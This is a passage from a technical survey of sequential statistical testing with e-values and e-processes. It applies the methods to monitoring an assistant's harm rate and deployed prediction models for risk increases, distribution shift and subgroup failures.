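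The numeraire needs a single alternative distribution. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) proposes several criteria for composite alternatives. With a prior on the alternative, the bet that grows fastest on average is a Bayes factor. It averages over both hypotheses, as Wald did, but the prior on the null is chosen so that the Bayes factor's expected value is at most 1 under every null distribution. Without a prior on the alternative, one can maximise the growth rate under the worst alternative, which is called GROW (growth-rate optimal in the worst case), or use a relative version of this criterion.

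In the severity example, an unknown alternative is easy to handle. Any alternative with an average score above 0.02 leads to a bet of the form $1+\lambda(x-0.02)$, and only λ depends on the mix of harms. The gambler can start with a small λ and adjust it using past scores, as she did earlier with her estimate of the failure rate.

### When every test supermartingale is powerless

Most of the tests in the earlier sections assumed independent responses. Suppose an operator wants to test that assumption because she suspects that harmful responses come in clusters. She doesn't know the assistant's rate of harmful responses and has no view on what it should be. Her null is that the marks are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a record depends on how many responses were harmful but not on their order. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence of binary marks behaves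 as if someone had drawn a rate at random and then produced independent responses at that rate. A test that limits false alarms at every constant rate therefore also limits them for every such sequence.

No test supermartingale can help her. Suppose that after some history the next response multiplies the capital by $f_1$ if it is harmful and by $f_0$ if it is harmless. Every constant rate $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 is in the null and could have produced that history, so

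$$p f_1+(1-p) f_0\le 1\quad\text{for all }0<p<1.$$

Letting $p$ approach 1 gives $f_1\le1$, and letting it approach 0 gives $f_0\le1$. The capital can never rise, whatever the data.

The supermartingale condition is too strict here because it must hold at every rate, including those the data have already made implausible. After 1,000 harmless responses, a rate of 99% is hardly credible, yet the next bet must still have no expected gain at that rate. *Testing exchangeability* describes this geometrically. A process might run at 1% for a while and then switch to 99%, at a time that depends on the data. A supermartingale under both constant rates has no expected growth before or after the switch, so it is also a supermartingale under the spliced process. The paper calls the set of all distributions reachable by such splicing, including limits, the fork-convex hull. For exchangeable binary data,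 this hull contains every distribution over binary sequences, including the clustered ones that the operator wants to detect.

Prior knowledge of the rate would restore some power. If the null allowed only constant rates between 0.5% and 2%, splicing would produce only processes whose chance of harm, given the past, stays in that range. A supermartingale could then detect clusters that push the chance above 2%, but not milder ones.

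The e-process in the paper needs no such knowledge. It uses universal inference against Markov alternatives, in which the chance of harm depends on whether the previous response was harmful. Let $n_{ij}$ count how often mark $j$ follows mark $i$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and let $k$ be the number of harmful responses among $n$. Then

$$R_n=\frac{\tfrac12\,J(n_{00},n_{01})\,J(n_{10},n_{11})}{(k/n)^k(1-k/n)^{n-k}},\qquad J(a,b)=\frac{\Gamma(a+\frac12)\,\Gamma(b+\frac12)}{\pi\,\Gamma(a+b+1)}.$$

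Each $J$ averages the likelihood over the unknown chance of harm after one kind of mark, using the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½). The factor ½ is the probability of the first mark under the alternative. The denominator is the likelihood at the best-fitting constant rate.

Take again the record of 400 responses with 12 harmful ones, and suppose that the first and last were harmless.

| Arrangement of the 12 harmful responses | Value of the e-process |
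|---|---|
| All isolated | 0.005 |
| Four adjacent pairs, four isolated | 6.8 |
| Five adjacent pairs, two isolated | 206 |
| Six adjacent pairs | about 10,000 |

Harmful responses make up 3% of every row, so the differences between rows come only from the order of the responses. Every test supermartingale would be at most 1 on all four records.

This e-process gives a power-one test against Markov alternatives, and the paper proves its power is rate-optimal. The paper also extends the method to longer memories and to data with more than two categories. No test can detect every departure from exchangeability. For instance, if only the first response has a different rate from the rest, the one observation that could reveal this comes before the monitor has anything to compare it with.

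The batch e-variables of *Safe Testing* can also be ratios of mixtures, but *Testing exchangeability* points out that they are safe only at a fixed sample size. An operator could multiply the results of successive batches, but she could then stop only at the end of a batch, whereas the e-process lets her stop after any response.

### Contaminated data, with and without a pair

When a least-favourable pair does exist, nothing is lost by using it for worst-case betting. In their 2024 paper, later revised, Saha and Ramdas proved that the likelihood ratio of a pair $(Q_0,Q_1)$ is a GROW e-variable:

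$$\max_{E}\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal P_1}\ E_Q[\log E]=\mathrm{KL}(Q_1,Q_0),$$

where the maximum runs over all e-variables for the null. Two facts establish the result. High ratios are least frequent under $Q_1$, so the ratio grows at least as fast under every other alternative. And any e-variable for the whole null is also one for $Q_0$ alone, so against $Q_1$ it cannot grow faster than the likelihood ratio of those two distributions. The theorem requires neither convex sets nor distributions with full support, both of which *Safe Testing* had assumed in its existence result for such bets.

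For contaminated data, the least-favourable pair gives Huber's clipped likelihood ratio. As before, its false-alarm bound holds even if the contamination depends on earlier data. Saha and Ramdas prove that the worst-case growth rate also holds when an adversary sees all earlier data before corrupting the next observation from a failing system.

They extend Huber's result to hypotheses that are composite even before contamination. If the uncontaminated hypotheses have a least-favourable pair, the operator can find the least-favourable pair for the neighbourhoods around those two distributions and use it for the neighbourhoods around all the others. In the earlier example of normal harm scores, suppose the null allows any mean up to 0 and the alternative any mean from 1 upwards, with 5% contamination. The right test is then the same as for means of exactly 0 and 1, with factors clipped at 0.39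 and 2.59.

A pair also simplifies problems in which the bet must meet an extra requirement. *Optimal e-variables under constraints* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the operator can often find the best unrestricted bet first and then transform it, including when the requirement is privacy. Suppose each user's device reports whether a response was harmful, but sometimes reports the opposite so that no single report reveals much. If either report may be at most $e\approx2.7$ times as likely after one kind of response as after the other, the best scheme reports the truth 73% of the time. The reported rate of harmful responses is then 27.4% when the assistant is sound and 28.3% when 3% of its responses are harmful. The one-sided test needs about 14,000 responses, compared with 228 without privacy, because the random answers destroy information that even the best bet under the constraint cannot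 recover.

Where the clean problem has no pair, the 2024 paper builds a robust bet from the reverse information projection. Suppose, in the severity example, that grading errors can shift the probability of any set of scores by up to 0.5 percentage points. The first step is to take the ratio of the alternative to its projection and clip it between two constants $c'$ and $c''$ from Huber's equations, here 0.959 and 3.06. Clipping alone does not guarantee validity, so the second step divides the clipped ratio $\ell$ by an upper limit on its expected value under the contaminated null:

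$$B(x)=\frac{\ell(x)}{\sup_{P\in\mathcal P_0}E_P[\ell(X)]+\varepsilon(c''-c')}.$$

The second term in the denominator accounts for the worst case of contamination, in which a probability of ε moves from the lowest value of the ratio to the highest. In the example, the denominator is 1.011, so a harmless response multiplies the capital by 0.948 and any harmful response multiplies it by 3.02.

If the grader in fact makes no mistakes, this test takes about 184 responses to detect the failure, compared with 70 for the non-robust bet. Part of that increase is avoidable. In an example this small, we can solve directly for the log-optimal bet against the contaminated null, which takes about 119 responses. Saha and Ramdas prove that the growth rate of their bet approaches the best non-robust rate as ε goes to zero, but they leave open whether the bet is optimal for a fixed ε.

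When the alternative is unknown, the robust test estimates it before each observation with a method that resists outliers, such as the sample median, and then projects, clips and divides as before. The false-alarm bound holds however poor the estimate is. The growth result needs more than estimates that converge, because their projections can still keep jumping between null distributions. In simulations with 99% normal data and 1% from a very wide Cauchy distribution, the ordinary tests fluctuated wildly under the null, while the robust ones did not grow. Each curve averages only ten runs, so the plots illustrate the theorem but don't measure error rates.

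### A neighbourhood against everything outside it

A bet designed for the worst case can be slow when the actual failure is much easier to detect. If the alternative begins exactly where the null ends, there is no useful worst case, because the closest distributions from the two sets coincide and their likelihood ratio is always 1. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, therefore do not target the worst case. Their null contains every distribution within total-variation distance $\varepsilon_0$ of a reference distribution $P$, and their alternative contains all other distributions.

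The observations fall into $d$ categories. For a system that sorts requests into four types, $P$ might be the mix of types during validation, and $\varepsilon_0$ the amount of drift that the operator tolerates. The best possible growth rate against an alternative $S$, written $\Gamma(S)$, is the KL divergence from $S$ to its projection onto the null. The aim is a single test that approaches this rate for whichever $S$ produces the data, a property Saha and Ramdas call instance optimality.

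#### The clipped bet

If the gambler knew that the data came from a distribution $U$ outside the null, her best factor for category $i$ would be

$$E_U(i)=\max\{a,\min\{b,\,U_i/P_i\}\},$$

where the limits $a<1<b$ solve

$$\sum_i(aP_i-U_i)^+=a\varepsilon_0,\qquad \sum_i(U_i-bP_i)^+=b\varepsilon_0.$$

In the paper's simulation, $P$ assigns 25% to each of four categories, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the true distribution is 37%, 8%, 30% and 25%. The raw ratios are 1.48, 0.32, 1.2 and 1. The equations give $a=0.4$ and $b=1.233$, so the factors become 1.233, 0.4, 1.2 and 1. Their average under $P$ is 0.958, and moving 5 points of probability from the category with the lowest factor to the one with the highest adds $0.05\times0.833=0.042$. The expected factor is therefore at most 1 under every distribution in the null. The projection is the true probabilities divided by the factors,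 which gives 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%.

Since the gambler does not know the true distribution, she estimates it from earlier observations. She adds one to the count of each category, computes the shares, and uses them as $U$ for the next bet. If the estimate lies inside the null, she does not bet. Every choice of $U$ gives a valid e-variable, so a bad estimate can reduce her capital but cannot raise the false-alarm probability above α. This is the plug-in method of Robbins and Siegmund with a projection added.

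#### The price of learning

To measure what the gambler loses by not knowing the distribution, Saha and Ramdas compare her capital $M_n$ with $W_n^*$, the capital from the best single valid bet that someone could choose after seeing all $n$ observations. For every possible sequence,

$$0\le\log W_n^*-\log M_n\le\log\binom{n+d-1}{d-1}.$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of different sets of counts that $n$ observations in $d$ categories can produce. Starting each count at one gives every such set the same probability, so the gambler's predictions fall short of the best fit in hindsight by at most a factor equal to the binomial coefficient. The rest of the proof shows that projecting each estimate onto the null adds nothing to the loss.

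With four categories, the bound is 12.1 after 100 observations and 16.9 after 500. In the simulated example, a gambler who knew the distribution would have gained about 5.9 and 29.5 in log capital at those points. The bound therefore does not guarantee any profit at 100 observations, though in the long run it is small compared with the gains. The simulation, which used 10,000 runs and α = 5%, shows how pessimistic the bound is at the start.

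| Test | Log growth per observation | log 20 divided by growth | Simulated average stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-favourable pair | 0.0155 | 194 | 195.3 |
| Adaptive clipped bet | rises towards 0.0590 | – | 98.1 |
| Bet that knows the true distribution | 0.0590 | 51 | 52.7 |

To use a least-favourable pair, the designer has to specify an alternative. The paper used the neighbourhood of 5 points around the distribution 37%, 13%, 25% and 25%, and the true distribution lies on its edge. The pair is 30%, 20%, 25%, 25% against 32%, 18%, 25%, 25%. Its null member is the same projection as above. The test is slow because the other member gives factors of only 1.067 and 0.9 in the first two categories and no bet on the third, where the informed gambler gains 20% each time. The adaptive test detects the failure in half the time without needing a specified alternative.

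The comparison would look different nearer the worst case. If the data came from 32%, 18%, 25% and 25%, the pair's test would need about 1,775 observations, and no test with the same error bound could do better on average. The adaptive test would still have to learn the distribution from very weak evidence. Simulating a single alternative is not enough to find where one test overtakes the other. Adaptation has little to offer in the assistant example, which has only two marks. When the imperfect grader was in fact accurate, the pair's test needed about 550 responses, close to the lower limit of 507. With more categories, a system can fail in more ways, and a test built for one fixed worst case suits most of them badly.

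#### Two limits on the stopping time

Saha and Ramdas prove that for any fixed alternative that gives every category some probability, the adaptive test's average stopping time approaches the general lower bound, $\log(1/\alpha)/\Gamma(S)$, as α goes to zero. When α is one in a million, the informed gambler in the simulated example would need about 234 observations and the least-favourable pair about 894. The adaptive test's loss from learning matters less at such strict levels, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

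The theorem doesn't cover failures that lie ever closer to the null while α stays fixed. For these, the paper adds a process that tests one suspicious group of categories at a time. After 1, 2, 4, 8, … observations, it picks the categories that have been more frequent than $P$ predicts. It then opens a new account and bets, for the same number of observations again, that their combined share exceeds the largest value the null allows. The stake is proportional to the excess seen so far. When the betting period ends, the account keeps its remaining capital. The accounts start with 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … of the initial capital, and these fractions add up to 1.

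If the total-variation distance of $S$ from $P$ exceeds the tolerance by Δ, this process raises an alarm after an average of at most

$$\frac{C}{\Delta^2}\left[d+\log\frac1\alpha+\log\log\frac{e^e}{\Delta^2}\right]$$

observations, for some constant $C$. The double logarithm is the one in Farrell's bound. It arises because the account that eventually succeeds is roughly number $\log(1/\Delta)$ in the series, and its small initial share costs about twice the logarithm of that number. The order is the best possible, but the paper gives no value for $C$, so the formula cannot tell an operator how long she would wait.

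Putting half of the initial capital into each process preserves both guarantees and reduces log capital by at most log 2, or about 0.69. The combined test has power one against every distribution outside the neighbourhood. With a suitable search tree, the computation per observation grows only with the logarithm of the number of categories.

These results apply to data with finitely many categories. The false-alarm bound holds even when observations are dependent, because each bet remains valid as long as the distribution of the next observation, given the past, stays in the neighbourhood. The regret bound, which compares the gambler with the best fixed bet, holds for any sequence. The results on stopping times, however, require independent observations from a single distribution. Saha and Ramdas expect the statistical arguments to carry over to other convex neighbourhoods, while the explicit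 formulas and the fast algorithm depend on the total-variation distance.

### E-detectors

For change detection, CUSUM needs a likelihood ratio, and its robust version needs a least-favourable pair. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, replaced both with e-processes. An e-detector is a nonnegative process $M_n$ with

$$E_P[M_\tau]\le E_P[\tau]$$

for every finite stopping time τ and every distribution $P$ that the system may follow while it is sound. If the monitor raises an alarm when $M_n$ reaches γ, then $\gamma\le E_P[M_T]\le E_P[T]$, so the average run length is at least γ.

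The construction extends the earlier argument in which a new gambler arrives before every response. Each gambler now starts an e-process whose expected value, given the data before it, is at most 1. By time $T$, the monitor has started $T$ of them, so their sum has expected value at most $E_P[T]$. The sum is therefore an e-detector, and so is the largest of the e-processes, because it never exceeds the sum.

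For the promise about average severity, the version that takes the largest value is as simple as CUSUM:

$$M_n=E(x_n)\,\max(M_{n-1},1),\qquad M_0=0,$$

with the factors 0.954, 3.26 and 5.56 from the start of this section's example. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 responses for every mix of harms within the promise. If the assistant starts to produce 3% minor and 3% severe harms, the alarm comes after roughly $9.21/0.0426\approx216$ responses. As with CUSUM, the actual run length will usually be longer than the guaranteed one, and simulating it for particular mixes does not prove that a lower threshold is safe for all of them.

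If the operator does not know how the assistant will fail, she can run several detectors with different values of λ and average them. The average is also an e-detector, so the threshold stays the same. The survey *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the number of detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between the sound distributions and the failing ones. Shin and colleagues derive explicit upper bounds on the worst average delay that hold at finite thresholds. They work out the cases of binary and bounded data, using basketball statistics as a running example.

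The short recursion works only because the bet on each response is itself an e-variable. With an e-process like the one for exchangeability, the monitor has to keep a separate calculation for every possible starting time, so the work grows with the length of the record unless she discards old ones.

The shrinking stakes that earlier gave a lifetime bound on false alarms also work for e-processes. If the threshold is 20 and a failure begins after 10,000 sound responses, the severity bet with these stakes takes at most about 500 more responses on average to detect the failure, again ignoring overshoot.

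## 2021–2026: monitoring deployed prediction models

The developer in our example promised a harm rate of at most 1%, so the null had a known boundary. A hospital or bank that uses a prediction model rarely has such a number. It knows how often the model erred on a test sample before deployment and expects roughly the same error rate in use. The data keep changing, as patients get older or interest rates fall. A monitor that tests whether the data still follow their old distribution would also raise alarms about the many changes that do no harm.

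### A tolerated rise in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed testing the model's risk instead, and later work builds on their formulation. Risk here means the expected value of a bounded loss, for example the probability of a wrong prediction. If $R_S$ is the risk before deployment and $R_T$ the risk in use, the null is

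$$R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the operator tolerates. Any change in the data belongs to the null as long as the risk stays within this limit.

The operator knows neither the old risk nor the current one, so the test compares a bound on each. A held-out sample from before deployment gives an upper bound $U_S$ on the old risk, and this bound fails with probability at most $\delta_S$. Each new label updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the current risk. These lower bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that they are all correct at once with probability at least $1-\delta_T$. The construction assigns each possible risk $r$ a gambler who bets that the true risk is higher, and $L_t$ is the smallest $r$ whose gambler has not yet reached a capital of $1/\delta_T$. The monitor raises an alarm when $L_t>U_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$.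 A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to fail, so its probability over the monitor's lifetime is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a simulated classifier for two overlapping classes. It misses 33% of positive cases and wrongly flags 6% of negative ones, so its risk depends on the proportion of positives. With 25% positives before deployment, the risk is 12.7%. A tolerance of 5 percentage points puts the limit at 17.7%, which the classifier exceeds when more than 44% of cases are positive. For each of 20 proportions, they ran 250 simulations, drawing up to 2,000 new cases in batches of 50. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses detected harmful shifts more often and sooner than the standard Hoeffding bound, and the betting bound did best.

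The size of the held-out sample limits how small an increase in risk the monitor can detect. With 1,000 cases, $U_S$ lies about 2.5 points above the estimated old risk, so an alarm typically requires a risk above 20.2% instead of 17.7%. If between 44% and 53% of new cases are positive, the risk exceeds the tolerance, but the monitor will usually never raise an alarm, however many new cases arrive. Only a larger held-out sample narrows this gap, and halving it takes about four times as many cases.

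Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only moving the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm, although the two researchers consider this arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. For photographs with artificial fog, a second model returned a set of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Only the densest of three fog levels reliably reduced this share by more than the tolerated 5 points.

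They also showed that an ordinary confidence bound can exceed its stated error rate when it is updated continuously. They tested a 90% lower bound from the normal approximation on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The bound held its 10% error rate when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. When they updated it throughout a run of 1,000 tosses, the share of runs in which it had risen above 60% at some point soon passed 10%. Dividing the permitted 10% among the checks restores the guarantee, but the resulting bounds were looser than the betting bound at every sample size.

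If the risk drifts during deployment, the test applies to its average since the start, so the null can remain true for some time after the model has failed. Suppose the classifier has a risk of 12.7% for the first 1,000 cases and 26% from then on. The average passes 17.7% only after about 600 further cases, and an alarm before that would count as false. For such changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest Lorden's construction, which replaces the lifetime bound on false alarms with a bound on the average run length.

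### Betting on the current risk

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the risk at each moment instead of its average. If $z_t$ is the loss at step $t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their null is

$$E[z_t\mid\text{the past}]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{at every step }t.$$

The gambler's capital is

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\bigr),\qquad 0\le\lambda_i<1/\varepsilon,$$

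which has the same form as the bet on average severity in the previous section. The data may shift in any way and depend on the past, and the false-alarm bound still holds if the expected loss never exceeds ε. The operator has to state an absolute limit, but she needs no held-out sample to estimate the old risk.

The stake depends on the mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of earlier losses:

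$$\lambda_t=\frac{\hat\mu-\varepsilon}{\hat\sigma^2+(\hat\mu-\varepsilon)^2},$$

limited to the range from 0 to $1/(2\varepsilon)$. When earlier losses average less than ε, the gambler does not bet, so a long sound period costs her little capital. She may still be slow to start betting again. If the risk is 5% for 1,000 steps and then 20%, with a limit of 10%, the average over the whole record passes the limit only after about 500 more steps. The average over the last 50 steps passes it after about 17.

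Timans and colleagues therefore also use a sliding window of the model's recent losses. If the monitor uses the window only to set its stakes, the false-alarm bound still holds, because each stake depends only on past data. If the monitor also recalculates its capital from the window alone, it discards earlier betting losses, as CUSUM does, and Ville's inequality no longer bounds the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime.

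Their experiments used 10% for both the risk limit and the permitted false-alarm probability, and repeated each run 50 times. In one, the share of photographs unlike those in an image classifier's training data rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. Another used a land-use classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images and tested on the following five years. A third used about 12,000 recordings of a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. Raising an alarm whenever the average observed loss passed 10% was fast but produced too many false alarms. The betting test had the shortest delays among the methods that kept false alarms within the limit.

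Timans and colleagues run one such test for every setting of the model's decision threshold and discard those that fail. The 10% bound applies to each setting separately, so an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting has survived so far has no guarantee for the resulting series of decisions.

### Separating harmless from harmful shift

Another approach keeps the old data as the reference but allows for certain changes. It builds on conformal test martingales, which test whether the data are exchangeable. The monitor gives each case a score, such as the size of the model's error. The conformal p-value of a new case is the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. For exchangeable data, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so a gambler can bet against uniformity. For example, each p-value $p$ can multiply her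 capital by $1+b\,(p-\tfrac12)$, where she picks $b$ from −1, 0 and 1 before seeing $p$.

The previous section showed that no test supermartingale has power against exchangeable binary data. Conformal martingales avoid this problem because the gambler sees only the p-values, not the data behind them. Because she has less information to condition on, the game can be fair under the null and still let her win under the alternative.

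Podkopaev and Ramdas found two weaknesses in these martingales. The classifier in their simulation was built for data with 25% positives. When the share was 75% from the first case, the martingales did not grow, because they compare each case only with others from the same stream. Even when the change came after 100 sound cases, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs. They also behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmless or harmful.

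*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses both weaknesses. It starts with a calibration set from before deployment and weights its cases to correct for a change in the inputs. To see why the weights are needed, suppose half the calibration patients are young and half are old, and the model's error is larger for every old patient than for any young one. If 80% of patients after deployment are young, unweighted p-values are too large on average. A gambler who always bets on large p-values would then reach a capital of 20 after about 27 patients, even though the model is as accurate as ever for both age groups.

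The remedy is to weight each young calibration patient by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each old one by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A young patient's p-value then lies between 0.2 and 1, and an old patient's between 0 and 0.2. Since 80% of the new patients are young, the p-values are uniform again and the gambler gains nothing.

The monitor runs two martingales. One tracks only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the monitor starts to estimate weights. The other bets on the weighted p-values and determines when to raise the alarm. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. New weights are enough to correct for a moderate shift towards younger patients. If the patients are much older than any in the calibration set, no weights can correct for the shift, and the monitor raises an alarm. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the errors change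 but the ages do not, so an alarm without a change in the inputs points to a new relationship between age and sepsis. In simulations of these three cases, averaged over 20 runs, the monitor reacted as intended in all three.

The false-alarm bound assumes that the estimated weights are correct. If they are wrong, a harmless change can cause false alarms more often than the bound allows. Prinster and colleagues have corrected their theory, which omitted a necessary assumption about the unordered collection of observations. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

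"Harmful" has a different meaning here than in the tests of risk. If 80% of the new patients were old instead of young, the model's average error would rise, but suitable weights would again make the p-values uniform, so the monitor would raise no alarm. It would widen the model's prediction intervals so that they still contained the truth as often as promised. An operator who cares about the average error itself also needs a test of risk.

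### Conditioning on the number of events

When mortgage rates fall, more borrowers refinance and repay their old loans early. A model that predicts early repayment then underestimates the total, even if it still separates likely from unlikely cases just as well. The overall level of early repayment changes from month to month for reasons outside the model, so a test of how well the model tells loans apart has to be valid for every possible sequence of monthly levels.

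Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, removes the level by conditioning. If $\theta_{it}$ is the log odds that the model predicts for loan $i$ in month $t$, the true log odds are assumed to be

$$\alpha_t+\beta_t\theta_{it}.$$

The level $\alpha_t$ raises or lowers all loans together. The slope $\beta_t$ states how much of a predicted difference is real: at 1 the differences are right, and at 0.5 the model exaggerates them twofold. Given that $M$ loans were repaid early, the probability that they were exactly the loans in the set $S$ is

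$$P(S\mid M)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta_t\sum_{i\in S}\theta_{it}\right)}{\sum_{|A|=M}\exp\left(\beta_t\sum_{i\in A}\theta_{it}\right)}.$$

The level has disappeared because every set of $M$ loans contains the same factor $e^{M\alpha_t}$.

If two loans have predicted probabilities of early repayment of 1% and 2%, and exactly one was repaid early, it was the 2% loan with probability 66.9% under a slope of 1 and 58.7% under a slope of 0.5. A gambler who bets on a slope of 0.5 against a slope of 1 multiplies her capital by 0.88 if it was the 2% loan and by 1.25 if it was the other, whatever happened to mortgage rates that month. Slopes above 1 make the 2% loan even more likely, which lowers her expected capital, so the same bet is valid for every slope of at least 1 and every level. The product of the monthly multipliers is a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality applies to it.

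Xu tested the method on 1.3 million loans from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac. The monitor used 20,000 loans each month, about 1.5% of which were repaid early. Xu retrained one model every January and froze others after a given year. The slope was 0.759 in the initial period from 2001 to 2003. Xu set the null hypothesis at a slope of at least 0.646, allowing for sampling error and a tolerance of 0.10. A second test tracked the level, and a third tracked changes in the slope in either direction.

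| Model and period | Slope below 0.646 | Level outside tolerance | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, 2004–2015 | no alarm | January 2004 | up, January 2005 |
| Frozen in 2003, 2004–2015 | no alarm | January 2004 | down, March 2005 |
| Retrained, 2016–2025 | no alarm | January 2018 | up, August 2019 |
| Frozen in 2015, 2016–2025 | no alarm | January 2018 | down, April 2018 |

The dates show when the first alarm occurred. The model frozen in 2015 had an average slope of 0.760 over the following decade, well within the tolerance, so the slope test was correct not to raise an alarm. The levels changed enough to trigger their alarm in every run.

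Many banks instead track the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen loan that was repaid early than to one that was not. Xu resampled the retrained model's data with a constant slope, and this reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance of the AUC before 2016 and 70% after. The intervals are wide (57–100% and 48–100%), but much of the apparent change in the model's quality may come from chance and the mix of loans. The slope does not measure ranking, since doubling all predicted log odds halves the slope but leaves the ranking unchanged.

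Ignoring the level slows detection. In simulations where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55, a restarted version of the slope test took a median of 45 months to detect the change, compared with 16 for a CUSUM based on the model's scores. But that CUSUM raised alarms in about 81% of runs in which only the level had changed. Xu reports that several preregistered criteria failed, including one requiring a detection delay at most half that of the best competitor, and that the main slope test was chosen after the results were known. The failed criteria and the late choice of test weaken the mortgage data as evidence that the test works well in practice, but they do not affect the proof of the false-alarm bound.

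### Many groups at once

A model can work well on average and still fail for one group of users. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) consider $k$ parallel streams of data, for instance one for each type of medical image, with a gambler betting on each. The null hypothesis is that the model works as intended on every stream. They study how to combine the gamblers' capital.

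Suppose our assistant serves ten language groups and gives one response to each per round. Each group's gambler bets on a rate of 3% against 1%. The monitor can wait until one gambler's amount reaches 200, the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests at 5%, or until the average or the product of the ten amounts reaches 20. Bharti and colleagues propose a balanced test, which uses half the average plus half the product.

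| Rule | One group at 3%, nine at 1% | All ten groups at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest capital (Bonferroni) | 403 | 403 |
| Average | 403 | 228 |
| Product | rarely detects it | 23 |
| Balanced | 455 | 28 |

The figures are upper limits on the average number of rounds, ignoring overshoot. The product pools all the evidence, but it also includes losses from bets on sound groups. Here the product grows only if more than 41% of the groups fail. The balanced test is close to the best rule in both columns, and splitting its initial capital reduces its log capital by at most log 2.

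The general bounds of Bharti and colleagues follow the same pattern. For many streams and a small α, the Bonferroni test's expected time is of the order $\log(1/\alpha)+\log k$, regardless of how many streams fail. The balanced test matches this when one stream fails, and its leading term falls to $\log(1/\alpha)/k$ when all streams fail. In a simulation with 250 streams and α = 1%, the product did not reject within 1,000 steps when only a few streams failed. With 30% of streams failing, all four tests needed roughly 140 to 200 steps. With 75% failing, the product and the balanced test needed about 50 or fewer.

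The researchers also tested a medical image model on ten groups, defined by type of scan and part of the body. Its predictions were off by at least 5 points on average in eight of the groups, and the product and balanced tests detected this first. After the researchers corrected every group except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and average tests were fastest, and the balanced test was nearly as fast.

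The product is valid only if the streams are independent within each round. If two groups always receive the same mark and 1% of responses are harmful, each harmful response multiplies the product by 9, and the product's expected growth factor is 1.04 instead of 1. The false-alarm bound then fails for the product and the balanced test, but still holds for the average and the Bonferroni test. A fault in a shared component could easily make several groups fail together, so I would use the average unless there is good reason to assume independence.

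### Late, missing and proxy labels

These tests require the true outcome, or label, of each case, and Timans and colleagues assume that a label arrives at every step. If all labels arrive after the same delay, the false-alarm bound still holds and the alarm comes later by that delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for labels that arrive in delayed batches.

Delays that depend on the outcome are more dangerous. A hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days may learn of a readmission after a week, but must wait the full 30 days to confirm that there was none. If the monitor uses labels as they arrive, the bad outcomes come first. In the assistant example, three harmful marks before any harmless ones are enough to cause a false alarm. Using each label only after the full 30 days restores the bound but causes a month's delay.

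If labels are missing at random, the test only takes longer. When a grader checks a random tenth of the assistant's responses, the test of 3% against 1% still needs 228 labels, which take about 2,280 responses to collect. But if labels come from user complaints, harmful responses may be twice as likely to receive one as harmless responses. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% then has a rate of 1.98% among its labelled responses, which makes a false alarm certain in the long run. If harmful responses are half as likely to receive a label, an assistant at 3% has a labelled rate of only 1.5%, and the test will usually miss it. The operator can avoid both errors by choosing responses to label at random. She may check suspicious ones more often, provided she records the probability of each check and weights the results by its inverse.

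Without labels, a monitor can track only inputs and predictions, as the input martingale in *WATCH* does. It can detect an unfamiliar population, but no amount of unlabelled data will let it detect a change in outcomes among the same kinds of patients, such as one caused by a new microbe.

When a monitor uses proxy labels, such as an automatic grader's marks or readmissions as a sign of poor care, its false-alarm bound holds only for the error rate measured with those labels. If the operator can limit how far this rate differs from the true one, she can widen the null to cover the difference, as with the imperfect grader in the section on least-favourable pairs. The bound then holds for the true error rate too, though detection is slower. It may no longer hold if the difference grows beyond that limit, so she needs to keep comparing a random sample of proxy labels with the truth.

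### Predictions that change the outcome

When clinicians act on a correct prediction and the treatment works, the prediction looks wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would return to hospital within 30 days without further care. A follow-up appointment for each flagged patient prevents half of these readmissions, so only 30 patients return. The observed positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that prove correct, is then 30% instead of 60%. A monitor that requires at least 50% raises a false alarm because the appointments prevented readmissions that the model had correctly predicted.

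The bias can also hide a failure. If clinicians arrange follow-up for the patients who seem most at risk, those left without it do better than the average patient would without it, so the model's low-risk predictions look more reliable than they are. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that a monitor that ignores these effects can lose false-alarm control, power or both. Hospitals may also be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the model earlier labelled high-risk, which would make its warnings partly self-fulfilling.

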